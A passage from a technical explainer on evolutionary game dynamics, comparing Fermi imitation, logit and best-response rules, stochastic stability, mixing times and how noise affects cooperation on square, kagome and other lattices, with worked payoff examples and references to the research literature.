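As β goes to infinity, the Fermi rule becomes what Traulsen and Hauert call "imitate the better", in which a player copies another player who earned more and ignores one who earned less. The logit rule instead approaches best response. A common mistake is to say that the Fermi rule does too. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), which uses the Fermi rule to model whether AI researchers would follow voluntary ethical guidelines, makes this mistake in a footnote. It does not affect the paper's results, because all the simulations use β = 5.

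Rock–paper–scissors shows the difference. Suppose that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and that eighteen of twenty players choose Rock and two choose Scissors. Rock players average 0.11 per game and Scissors players −0.95. A Rock player who switched to Paper would average 0.79, so under best response the next player to revise chooses Paper. Under the Fermi rule, players cannot switch to Paper, whatever the value of β, because nobody plays it and they can only copy one another. When β is very large, the two Scissors players copy Rock, and the whole population then plays Rock forever.

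The two rules can differ even when every strategy is present. If one of the two Scissors players switches to Paper, Paper becomes by far the best strategy. But when the remaining Scissors player revises, it compares itself with a Rock player 18 times out of 19, and it copies Rock with near certainty because Rock earned more. An imitator with a very large β copies anyone who did better, even if another strategy did better still. As Altrock and Traulsen point out, the direction of change is therefore no longer certain with three or more strategies, because it depends on which two players meet.

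In their own process, the highest earner always replaces the lowest, so the direction of change is again certain except when payoffs tie. In rock–paper–scissors among 33 players, if losing subtracts more from a player's payoff than winning adds, the starting mix determines which strategy takes over. If losing subtracts only half as much as winning adds, many starting mixes lead to a cycle that never ends.

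Even with only two strategies, copying the better earner can produce the opposite outcome to best response. In the fivefold pot described earlier, best response leads all four players to contribute, and each earns 4. Under the Fermi rule with very large β, a group that starts with one free-rider ends with four, and everyone earns nothing. Raising β makes this outcome more likely because players copy the higher earner more reliably, even though each would earn more by contributing.

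People probably still repeat the claim because it is nearly true in the most familiar case, a large well-mixed population where two strategies are both present. There the population moves in the same direction under both rules, though at different speeds. If cooperation has the higher payoff, the share of cooperators, x, grows in proportion to x(1 − x) under imitation and to 1 − x under best response. Imitation therefore produces no growth when x is zero, which is where growth under best response is fastest.

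### Do rankings from weak selection carry over?

With three or more strategies, the ranking of strategies often changes as the selection intensity β increases. Wu and colleagues generated random games and found that at least two strategies swapped ranks at some β in about a quarter of games with three strategies, more than half of those with four, and almost all of those with eight. Games with five strategies averaged more than one swap.

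These percentages don't measure how often weak selection picks the wrong winner, because they count a swap between the two least common strategies as much as a change of leader, and the payoffs in games that researchers study are not random. But Wu and colleagues also prove that for any chosen β there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap ranks at exactly that value, if the population is large enough. So no level of selection is low enough to make the weak-selection ranking reliable in every game.

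Wang and Durrett (2018), in a follow-up with the same title as Wu and colleagues' paper, work through a version of rock–paper–scissors in which the ranking changes. Each row gives a strategy's payoffs against the three opponents:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so with rare mutations the population cycles from B to A to C and back to B. The next table shows the approximate share of time it spends on each strategy when the population is very large and β multiplies average payoffs.

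| Selection strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nβ = 1 | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| Nβ = 2 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Nβ large, β still small | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| β = 1 | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Limit of large β | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When selection is weak, a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its payoff advantages over each opponent at an even split. C earns 3 more than A and 1.5 less than B, so its total is the highest at 1.5. B's total is −0.5 and A's is −1.

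When Nβ is large, a strategy can take over only from the one it beats, and the population spends most time on the strategy that is hardest to replace. In a very large population, a mutant whose payoff exceeds everyone else's by a while it is rare takes over with probability 1 − exp(−βa). Only A can replace B, and a rare A mutant earns 1 more than the B players around it. A rare C mutant earns 4 more than the A players around it, so while β is small the population leaves A about four times as fast as it leaves B. Raising β further removes B's lead, because even a mutant with a small advantage is then almost certain to take over.

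*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same process to rank AI agents that play games against each other. Each agent, such as a version of the Go program AlphaGo, is a strategy, and its payoffs are its win rates against the others. Agents spread by the Fermi rule with rare mutations, and an agent's score is the share of time the population spends on it. In a biased version of rock–paper–scissors, Paper leads at intermediate values of the selection strength, α, but the scores are equal when α is low or high. The method uses the ranking at high α, where winning 51% of games against an opponent counts as much as winning 99%. Because the process may have no unique long-run distribution at infinite α, Omidshafiei and colleagues advise raising α until the ranking stops changing. For 56 training stages of the chess program AlphaZero, α made little difference to the ranking.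 *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) adapts the method to win rates estimated from a limited number of games, where a small error can change which of two closely matched agents appears to win. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimisation to rank larger sets of agents, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) extends the approach to games that unfold over time.

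## What does the logit rule favour in the long run?

A population of logit players in a potential game spends time in each state in proportion to exp(βΦ), where Φ is the potential, as the derivation of the Gibbs distribution showed. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) points out that this holds even if some players revise ten times as often as others. When noise is low, the population is nearly always in the states with the highest potential, which need not be the states with the highest payoffs.

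### The stag hunt

Suppose two players have the payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2. The potential is R − T = 1 when both cooperate, P − S = 2 when both defect, and 0 when their strategies differ. The weights are therefore exp(β) for mutual cooperation, exp(2β) for mutual defection, and 1 for each of the two mixed pairs.

| β | Both cooperate | Both defect | One of each | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
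| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 2.09 |

Mutual cooperation gives each player twice the payoff of mutual defection, yet at β = 3 both players defect 95% of the time. The potential measures how much a player would lose by switching strategy while the other player does not. That loss is 2 from mutual defection but only 1 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation breaks down more easily.

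Defection is also the safer choice against an unpredictable opponent. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting earns 2.5 on average and cooperating earns 2. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this property risk dominance. Miękisz (2012) explains in *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players* that the two criteria always agree in a two-strategy coordination game, because P − S > R − T can be rearranged to T + P > R + S.

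*Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) gives a formula for the average payoff in such games. With these payoffs, the average peaks at 2.38 at moderate noise, when β is about 0.77, then falls towards 2, the payoff for mutual defection, as β grows.

Twenty players who all play one another form 190 pairs, so full defection has a total potential 190 higher than full cooperation. Even at β = 0.1, full defection is about 180 million times as likely as full cooperation in the long run.

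The logit rule favours neither strategy in the stag hunt with payoffs 6, 1, 5 and 2, because both uniform states have the same potential. On a very large square lattice, Onsager's solution of the Ising model shows that half the players cooperate when K is above about 1.13. Below that value, most players settle on the same strategy, which is equally likely to be either one. At K = 1, about 96% of the players use the same strategy.

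### The prisoner's dilemma

In the donation game, defecting saves a player the cost c in each game, whatever the neighbour does. A player with z neighbours therefore gains zc by defecting, and cooperates at each revision with probability

1/(1 + exp[βzc]).

This formula does not depend on the benefit b or on the neighbours' strategies. With c = 1 and four neighbours, the probability of cooperating is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.40 at β = 0.1, 0.12 at β = 0.5 and 0.018 at β = 1. Cooperation always increases with noise (lower β), up to one half, because players cooperate only by mistake.

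Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) give the formula for two players in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*. They call a game additive if a player's gain from switching does not depend on what the others do. In the long run, each player in an additive game chooses each strategy with a fixed probability, independently of the others. A cooperator's neighbours are therefore no more likely to cooperate than anyone else, so the clusters that form under imitation do not form, and a lattice does not help cooperation. Extra neighbours reduce cooperation if β multiplies total payoffs. If β multiplies average payoffs, the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + exp[βc]) for any number of neighbours.

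Most prisoner's dilemmas are not additive. With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A player with four neighbours therefore gains between 4 and 8 by defecting. At β = 0.1, the player cooperates with probability 0.40 if all its neighbours defect and 0.31 if they all cooperate. Both probabilities stay below one half at any noise level, so cooperators remain a minority.

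### The snowdrift game

Suppose two players each earn 3 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, and when they differ, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 1. The potential of the pair is then −2 when both cooperate, −1 when both defect, and 0 when they differ. In the long run, two logit players differ 50% of the time at β = 0, 80% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 3. They swap roles from time to time, and Auletta and colleagues point out that both earn the same on average in the long run. At β = 3, this average is 2.93.

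In a large well-mixed population, the share of cooperators falls from one half at β = 0 to 43% at β = 1 and 35% at β = 10, approaching the one third given by the replicator equation.

A square lattice gives a different result at low noise. A link between a cooperator and a defector has a potential of 0, the highest a link can have. Every link in a checkerboard is of this kind, so the checkerboard has the highest possible potential. This is true of every snowdrift game, since T exceeds R and S exceeds P. In the example, switching would reduce a cooperator's payoff in the checkerboard from 4 to 0 and a defector's from 20 to 12. At β = 1, they switch with probabilities of 0.018 and 0.0003 respectively. Half the players therefore cooperate when noise is very low, as they do when noise is infinite. Fewer than half cooperate at noise levels in between.

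A symmetry argument shows which strategy is more common in all these games. Every state of a lattice population has a mirror image, in which each player uses the opposite strategy. Players who matched their neighbours still match them, so the coupling contributes equally to both potentials and only the field distinguishes them. If R + S is less than T + P, the state with more defectors has the higher potential, and therefore the greater weight at every β above zero, so defectors are in the majority on average. The argument holds whenever all players have the same number of neighbours, including in a well-mixed population. As with Fermi imitation in a well-mixed population, selection strength changes the size of the majority but not which strategy has it.

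### Does another kind of noise favour the same strategy?

Logit players seldom make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoff. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, modelled noise differently in 1993. Their players choose the best response except with a small fixed probability, when they choose at random regardless of how much payoff they lose. A third model, probit, adds normally distributed errors to the payoffs.

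Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics: Foundations, Deterministic Approximation, and Equilibrium Selection*, compares the three models through the cost of each mistake. Let η be the noise level, and let d be the payoff that a player loses by choosing the worse strategy. For small η, the probability of the mistake is roughly exp(−κ(d)/η), where κ(d) is its cost:

- For fixed-rate mutation, κ(d) = 1.
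- For logit, κ(d) = d.
- For probit, κ(d) = d²/4.

To leave an equilibrium, a large population needs a run of mistakes, and their costs add up. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, cooperators earn 3x − 2 more than defectors when their share is x. A population of defectors must therefore make mistakes until two thirds of it cooperates, with d shrinking from 2 to 0 on the way. A population of cooperators must make mistakes only until one third of it defects, with d shrinking from 1 to 0. Adding up κ(d) along each path gives these totals:

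| Noise | Cost of leaving full defection | Cost of leaving full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate mutation | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Logit | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Probit | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The time before the population leaves an equilibrium grows roughly as exp(N × cost/η), so as η goes to zero, the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium with the higher cost of leaving. Economists call a state stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive in this limit. Full defection is stochastically stable under all three models.

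Fixed-rate mutation, logit and probit all favour the risk-dominant strategy in every two-strategy coordination game played in pairs. Fixed-rate mutation depends only on the length of the path out of each equilibrium, while logit and probit also depend on the payoff losses along it. In these games, the payoff difference between the strategies changes linearly with the share of players using each one, so the equilibrium with the longer path out also has the larger losses along it.

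Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, found the general condition for this agreement. Suppose the log-odds of choosing one strategy over the other are βg(Δ), where Δ is the first strategy's payoff advantage and g never decreases. The noise is symmetric if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), so players respond to payoffs and not to the names of the strategies. Blume proves that symmetric noise always favours the risk-dominant strategy in a large enough population as β goes to infinity. Any asymmetric noise favours the other strategy in some coordination game.

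For example, if players were five times as sensitive to the payoff difference when cooperation is better as when defection is better, the barrier to leaving full cooperation in the table would rise from 0.17 to 0.83 under logit noise. This is higher than the 0.67 barrier to leaving full defection, so cooperation would win.

Under best response, a milder bias has no effect in the limit as mistakes become rare. Suppose mistakes in one direction are ten times as common as in the other, at every noise level. Leaving full defection still takes twice as many mistakes as leaving full cooperation, and when mistakes are rare enough, the need for extra ones outweighs any fixed factor. But under imitation with rare mutation, such a bias can change which strategy wins. Blume notes that James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that if mistake rates can depend on the state of the population without restriction,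 a suitable choice of noise can favour any equilibrium.

#### A hunt for three

The three models can disagree when payoffs are not linear. Sandholm uses a stag hunt in which hunting hare always pays 2 and hunting stag pays sx², where x is the share of stag hunters. This would be the average payoff if catching a stag took three people and paid each of them s, because x² is the chance that two random partners also hunt stag.

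At s = 7, hunting stag is better than hunting hare once about 53% of the population hunts stag. More players must therefore switch at a loss to leave all-hare than to leave all-stag, but the losses reach 5 on the way out of all-stag, compared with 2 on the way out of all-hare.

| Noise | Cost of leaving all-hare | Cost of leaving all-stag | Favoured at s = 7 | Stag favoured when s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
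| Fixed-rate mutation | 0.53 | 0.47 | Hare | 8 |
| Logit | 0.71 | 1.05 | Stag | 6 |
| Probit | 0.29 | 0.83 | Stag | About 5.4 |

Sandholm also calculated the long-run distributions for 100 players at s = 7 under two noisy versions of best response. With a fixed mutation rate of 10%, at least 88 players hunt hare nearly all the time. Under the logit rule with η = 0.25, or β = 4, all 100 hunt stag nearly all the time.

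A stronger condition than risk dominance guarantees agreement. For every a ≥ 0, the strategy must be ahead by more than a in at least as many population mixes as its rival. Neither strategy meets this condition at s = 7. Stag fails at a = 0 because hare is ahead in 53% of mixes. Hare fails at a = 1.5 because it is ahead by more than that in only 27% of mixes, compared with 29% for stag.

#### Two ways to imitate

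Imitation rules can also lead to different long-run outcomes, even when they produce the same average change from one moment to the next. In *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, Sandholm compares two rules that both lead to the replicator equation in a large population. Under the first, a player copies a random other player with probability proportional to that other player's payoff. Under the second, the probability of copying rises with the gap between a fixed maximum and the player's own payoff. One extra player of each strategy never switches, so every strategy can always be copied.

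In a coordination game where the first strategy always pays 2 and the second pays 1 + 2x when a share x plays it, neither strategy is risk-dominant. Copying success favours the first strategy, which pays 2 when everyone plays it. Dissatisfaction, with the maximum payoff set at 4, favours the second, which pays 3 when everyone plays it. With 100 players, the uniform state that each rule favours has roughly 90 times the long-run weight of the other uniform state. The replicator equation depends on the difference between the two switching probabilities, but the long-run distribution depends on their ratio. Under the Fermi rule this ratio is exp(βΔ), and the payoff advantages cancel over all the mixes in this game, so the rule favours neither strategy.

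#### Low noise among many players

The zero-noise limit can also be misleading when a population is large. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) mentions the classical result that the Gibbs distribution is the most random one possible for a given average potential. A uniform state can therefore have the highest potential but still be less likely than a huge number of states with slightly lower potential combined.

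Miękisz shows that, in a game with three strategies on a lattice, a strategy can be stochastically stable but almost never played if noise is low but fixed and the population is large enough. This can happen even when the strategy is both risk-dominant and best for everyone.

The strategy that wins in the zero-noise limit can lose when players make more mistakes. As a rough example, suppose the potential per player is 0.01 higher when everyone plays A than when everyone plays B, but a B player loses only 1 by slipping into strategy C, while an A player loses far more by any slip. With 1,000 players at β = 3, the all-A state is exp(30) times as likely as the all-B state. But if slips are independent, the states near all-B are together (1 + exp[−3])^1000, or about exp(49), times as likely as all-B alone, so the population is almost always near all-B. At β = 5, slips are rare enough for A to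 win, as in the zero-noise limit.

### How long does selection take?

In the two-player stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, a player leaves mutual cooperation after 1 + exp(β) revisions on average, and mutual defection after 1 + exp(2β). These waits are 21 and 404 revisions at β = 3, but 22,000 and 485 million at β = 10. Lower noise (larger β) therefore makes the long-run prediction sharper, but play also takes longer to reach it.

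Auletta and colleagues measure the delay by the mixing time, which is the number of revisions needed, from any starting state, to bring every event's probability within 1/4 of its long-run value. They prove that in two-player coordination games the mixing time grows as the exponential of β times the smaller of the two losses. The smaller loss here is 1, so the mixing time grows as exp(β). The snowdrift game behaves similarly, because the players can swap strategies only by first both playing the same one.

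The donation game has no such delay. A revising player's choice doesn't depend on anyone's current strategy, including their own, so the population reaches its long-run distribution once everyone has revised at least once. For twenty players, this takes about 72 revisions on average at any β.

#### Local interaction

In a larger stag hunt, the delay depends on who plays whom. Suppose twenty players with the same payoffs stand in a ring, each with two neighbours, and all cooperate at β = 3. A player earns 8 and would earn 6 by defecting, so it defects by mistake about once in 404 revisions. Each of its neighbours then earns 4 and would earn 5 by defecting. If one of them defects before the first player switches back, both defectors earn more by defecting than by cooperating, and defection usually spreads around the ring. The whole process takes roughly 800 revisions on average, or about six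 weeks if each player revises once a day.

If the same twenty players all play one another, a player gains by defecting only when at least seven others already defect. Setting β to 6/19 on total payoffs keeps the noise comparable, because β then has the same effect on average payoffs as in the ring. The exact formula then gives an average of about 1.2 million revisions before fewer than half the players cooperate, or nearly 160 years if each player revises once a day.

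Glenn Ellison, Peyton Young, and Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi studied how networks affect selection. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, by Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, describes how the mixing time depends on the number of players, n. On a ring, it grows no faster than a power of n, provided β grows no faster than the logarithm of n. When everyone plays everyone, it grows exponentially with n for any β above 1/n. The second result concerns a game with no risk-dominant strategy, so unlike the example with twenty players, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the network.

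Blume found that convergence without noise is faster when everyone interacts with everyone. Without noise, the population only has to settle into some equilibrium, whereas with noise it may first have to escape the wrong one.

#### Before the long run arrives

Auletta and colleagues look for metastable distributions to describe a population during a very long wait. A distribution is metastable for T steps if a population that starts in it stays within a small distance ε of it for all T steps.

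For the ring at β = 3, their result guarantees that a population of cooperators stays within ε = 0.1 of full cooperation for at least 40 revisions, and that a population of defectors stays equally close to full defection for at least about 16,000. If β grows faster than the logarithm of n, a population playing a game with a risk-dominant strategy on a ring approaches some metastable distribution from any starting state within a number of steps no greater than a power of n. It then stays there for longer than any power of n.

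Suppose everyone plays everyone in the game without a risk-dominant strategy. If the early majority and β are both large enough, almost all players adopt the same strategy within about n⁴ steps, and the population stays that way for much longer. Predicting behaviour over that period requires knowing where the population started, but the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting point.

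### Introspection dynamics

In introspection dynamics, a player compares its current strategy with one random alternative. This differs from the logit rule only when there are more than two strategies. Suppose three strategies have payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, β = 1, and a player is using the worst one. A logit player switches to the best strategy with probability 0.67. An introspective player considers the best strategy half the time and accepts it with probability 0.88, so it switches to that strategy with probability 0.44.

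In a potential game, the two rules nevertheless lead to the same long-run distribution. A player using A is as likely to consider B as a player using B is to consider A, so those probabilities cancel when the two moves are compared. The ratio of the acceptance probabilities is exp(β × the change in payoff), which equals exp(β × the change in potential). This is the same condition that gives the Gibbs distribution under the logit rule. The choice of rule therefore affects only how fast the population reaches that distribution. In games without a potential, the long-run distributions can differ.

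Introspection is particularly useful when players differ from one another, because copying somebody with other costs or abilities may make little sense. Foster and colleagues apply it to a public goods game in which player i can contribute α_i, a multiplier r_i increases that contribution, and all N players share the result. A player gives up α_i(1 − r_i/N) by contributing, whatever the others do, so the game is additive. In the long run, player i contributes with probability

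1/(1 + exp[β_iα_i(1 − r_i/N)]),

where β_i is that player's own selection strength. The probability exceeds one half exactly when r_i is greater than N.

The model can also include mutation. With probability 2μ, a revising player ignores payoffs and picks either action with equal probability. This changes the player's chance of contributing from p to (1 − 2μ)p + μ, which is closer to one half. In one example, three players have multipliers of 1, 3 and 9 and contributions of 1, 2 and 3. With β = 2 and μ = 0.1, the players contribute with probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.90.

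For the fivefold pot with four identical players and no mutation, the formula gives 56% cooperation at β = 1 and 92% at β = 10, both above the 50% maximum for Fermi imitation.

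## How does noise affect cooperation on a lattice?

Under Fermi imitation, cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma die out in a large well-mixed population but can sometimes survive on a lattice. Copying creates clusters of cooperators who mostly play one another, and a cooperator in a cluster can earn more than the defectors at the cluster's edge. The noise K affects how much temptation to defect these clusters can withstand. On some lattices they withstand the most when there is almost no noise, while on others, including the square lattice, cooperators need a moderate amount of noise to survive.

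Most of this work uses the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = b, with b above 1. A cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns b for each.

### Colonies of cooperators and gangs of defectors

Szabó and Tőke simulated square lattices of 40,000 to a million players. Each player played its four neighbours and itself, as in some of Nowak and May's models. Playing itself gave a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing. At K = 0.1, cooperators died out when b exceeded 1.847. At K = 0.5, cooperators died out when b exceeded 1.664, and defectors died out when it was below 1.269. Between 1.269 and 1.664, both strategies survived, and the share of cooperators fell as b rose.

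Without mutation, any finite population of imitators, including one on a lattice, eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. But on a very large lattice the mixed state lasts far longer than a simulation runs, so the share of cooperators settles at a steady value that does not depend on the starting mix.

Just below the upper threshold, cooperators live in scattered colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Just above the lower one, small groups of defectors move around among the cooperators. The payoffs explain this movement. A lone defector earns 4b, while each of its neighbours earns 4, with 3 coming from other cooperators and 1 from playing against itself. Eventually a neighbour copies the defector, and each of the two defectors then has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If b is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 that the cooperators beside them earn,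 so one of the two soon becomes a cooperator. If it is the original defector, the defection has moved one site. Groups that meet can merge, and noise occasionally makes a group split or disappear.

Without self-play, the cooperators beside the pair earn 3 instead of 4, so the gang shrinks only if b is below 1. Thresholds are therefore much lower in studies that leave self-play out. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) found in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* that cooperators on a square lattice with four neighbours and no self-play cannot survive above b = 1.078 at any noise level.

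Adding neighbours also hurts cooperators in this model. When Szabó and Tőke let players also interact with their four diagonal neighbours, the upper threshold was below 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried, even with self-play.

### How cooperators disappear

The share of cooperators falls continuously to zero at the upper threshold, as in the directed percolation model from physics. That model describes water seeping down through porous rock, where each wet pore may or may not wet the pores below it. The water can keep flowing forever only if the chance of passing it on is above a critical value. Otherwise it dries up at some depth. Depth in the rock corresponds to time on the lattice, and wet pores to cooperators. Cooperation can spread from one player to the next or die out locally, and once it has died out everywhere it cannot return.

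Many systems of this kind behave the same way close to the threshold, even though their details and thresholds differ. In two dimensions, the share of survivors is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power of about 0.58. At a tenth of the distance, the share is therefore still about a quarter as large, and it falls most steeply near the threshold. Szabó and Tőke measured powers of 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. At the lower threshold for K = 0.5, where defectors disappear, they measured 0.62 ± 0.05.

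Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, give the conditions for this behaviour. The system must have one changing quantity, a single stable state that it cannot leave, short-range interactions, and no special symmetry, conservation law or fixed disorder. A population of imitators cannot leave either universal cooperation or universal defection, but universal cooperation is unstable at the threshold where cooperators vanish, so only universal defection counts as a stable state.

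Simulations tested the prediction on a triangular lattice of up to 4,096 by 4,096 players, starting from a single cooperator among defectors. Directed percolation predicts that, at the threshold for survival, the chance of any cooperators being left after time t falls as t^−0.45, while their average number, counting runs in which they died out as zero, grows as t^0.23. The measured exponents were −0.44 and 0.22 for a two-player game, and −0.45 and 0.23 for a game in which every interaction involved three players. With T = 1.1 and K = 1, cooperators needed S to be above 0.038 in the two-player game and above 0.262 in the three-player one. In a large well-mixed population any S above zero would be enough, so the lattice makes survival harder at this noise level.

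The power also depends on the network. In *Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2006), each player has four neighbours on a random network, and the share of cooperators falls to zero linearly, so the power is 1.

### The best noise level on a square lattice

In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) left out self-play and measured the critical b, above which cooperators die out, over a wide range of noise levels K. On the square lattice, the critical b peaks near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as K goes to zero or infinity. At b = 1.05, cooperators therefore survive when noise is moderate but die out when it is very low or high.

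The reason lies in the size of the payoff gaps. At b = 1.05, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 and a defector with two earns 2.1. When a neighbouring cooperator and defector have equal numbers of cooperators around them, the defector is ahead, but by no more than 0.15. When the numbers differ, the gap is at least 0.9, and the player with more cooperating neighbours is ahead. Noise affects these small and large gaps very differently:

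| K | Defector with two cooperating neighbours copies a cooperator with two | Defector with one cooperating neighbour copies a cooperator with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.524 |

At K = 0.01, the defector's lead of 0.1 decides the comparison almost every time. At K = 0.3, that lead hardly matters, but the larger gap still does. At K = 10, neither matters much.

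Moderate noise helps cooperators because the larger payoff gaps favour them on average. In *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Wu and Holme (2009) explain that cooperators along the edge of a cluster earn more on average than the defectors facing them, but the highest earner there is a defector with three cooperating neighbours. When noise is very low, players almost always copy a higher earner, so that defector's strategy spreads. When noise is very high, copying is nearly random, so the cooperators' higher average doesn't help them. In their simulations with b = 1.02 and b = 1.045, the share of cooperators was highest at about K = 0.3.

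### Why triangles change the answer

The kagome lattice consists of triangles that touch at their corners. Each player belongs to two triangles and has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. But Szabó and colleagues found that on the kagome lattice the critical b is 3/2 at K = 0 and falls steadily towards 1 as noise increases.

Vukov and colleagues explain the value of 3/2 by following a single triangle of cooperators among defectors when noise is very low:

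1. Each of the three cooperators earns 2. Every defector next to the triangle touches one cooperator and earns b.
2. Call one of the cooperators Ann. She also belongs to a second triangle, with two defectors, Bob and Cat. Bob compares his b with Ann's 2 and copies her.
3. Ann now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. Cat touches both Ann and Bob and earns 2b.
4. If b is below 3/2, Cat earns less than Ann and copies her too. The second triangle is now full of cooperators, and each of them earns at least 2.

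Between steps 2 and 4, Bob has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so he switches back to defecting if he compares himself with a defector before Cat copies Ann. But Ann is safe in the meantime, and the attempt can start again.

The same attempt fails on a square lattice. Suppose that four cooperators form a two-by-two block, so that each earns 2. A defector beside the block copies one of its members, raising that member's payoff to 3. Another defector now touches both the new cooperator, who earns 1, and a different member of the block, who earns 2. It does not touch the cooperator who earns 3, because a square lattice has no triangles. This second defector earns 2b, more than either of its cooperating neighbours, so it has no reason to copy them, and the block member beside it may copy it instead. With noise, the defector sometimes copies the block member anyway, since 2b is only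 slightly above 2.

Cooperators do not fill the kagome lattice either, because they stop spreading where a defector touches cooperators from two separate branches and earns 2b or more. Wu and Holme found many isolated groups of five cooperators, each made of two triangles with a common corner. To estimate the share of cooperators, they divided the 5 cooperators in a group by the total of those 5, their 8 neighbours, and half of the next 14 players, whom other groups may share. This gives 5/20, or 0.25. At K = 0.01 the simulated share was 0.256, and it stayed nearly constant as b increased, until cooperators disappeared at about b = 1.5.

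Cooperators can be few even where the critical b is high. At low b, the share of cooperators on the kagome lattice is highest at moderate noise, even though they survive to a much higher b at low noise. As b rises, the share peaks at both zero and moderate noise, and at still higher b it peaks only at zero noise. Wu and Holme saw the same progression on a square lattice with eight neighbours, where cooperators at K = 0.01 disappear at about b = 1.2.

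#### How general is the triangle condition?

Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive as the noise K goes to zero when a chain of overlapping triangles spans the whole network. Their simulations of the triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours fit the conjecture, as do results for the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles and where cooperators die out at low noise.

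Having many triangles does not by itself raise the critical b much. Szabó and colleagues also tried a lattice made of groups of four, in which each player is linked to the other three members of its group and to one outsider. It has more triangles than the kagome lattice, but they do not connect one group to the next, and the critical b is almost the same as on the square lattice. A group of cooperators has trouble converting its neighbours because a convert in the next group has only one cooperating neighbour. The convert earns 1, while each of the three defectors in its group earns at least b, so it soon switches back.

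The conjecture has at least one exception. When players stand in a line and each interacts with the two nearest players on either side, overlapping triangles run through the whole line, but cooperators and defectors never coexist, and the population switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as b rises. If each player has only one neighbour on each side, cooperators cannot survive at any b above 1, because a cooperator at the edge of a cluster earns at most 1 and the defector facing it earns at least b.

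Szabó and colleagues list the body-centred cubic lattice, where each player has eight neighbours, among the structures that behave like the kagome lattice, and say that triangles span all of them. But the body-centred cubic lattice has no triangles, because players at the centres of cubes are linked only to players at the corners, and corner players only to those at the centres. Szabó and colleagues call these results preliminary. If the result for this lattice is right, something other than triangles can also protect cooperators at low noise.

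Loops longer than triangles also affect cooperation. Vukov and colleagues compared two random networks with four neighbours per player, one almost free of short loops and one built from triangles that meet at single corners. The first behaves like the square lattice, with a peak near K = 0.37, but has a higher critical b than that lattice. The second behaves like the kagome lattice and also has a higher critical b than its lattice counterpart. The longer loops on both lattices reduce the critical b because they bring the branches of a growing cluster back together, where a single defector can exploit several cooperators at once. Among the four structures, the random network of triangles has the highest critical b at low noise, and the random network almost free of short loops has the highest above about K = 0.4.

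### Approximations that miss the effect

Simulations give the critical b only for the cases simulated, so physicists have tried to calculate it. The mean-field approximation treats each player as meeting random members of the population, so it leaves out clusters and predicts that cooperators disappear for every b above 1.

The pair approximation tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy, but otherwise treats a player's neighbours as independent. It correctly predicts that cooperators and defectors can coexist, but at low noise its critical b for the square lattice rises to 2, while the simulated value falls to 1. The defector that stops the two-by-two block from growing earns 2b because it is next to two particular cooperators at the same time. Describing this pattern takes at least four players in a square, and an approximation based on such squares reproduces the peak and the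 fall to 1. Using blocks of nine players brings the approximation closer to the simulated values.

A three-player approximation is enough to predict the critical b correctly on the kagome lattice, because the important pattern there is a triangle. On the random network without triangles, five- and eight-player approximations fail at low noise, and Vukov and colleagues needed eleven players. That network has hardly any short loops, so part of the difficulty must come from correlations between players who are far apart.

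### Very noisy copying, and games with b below 1

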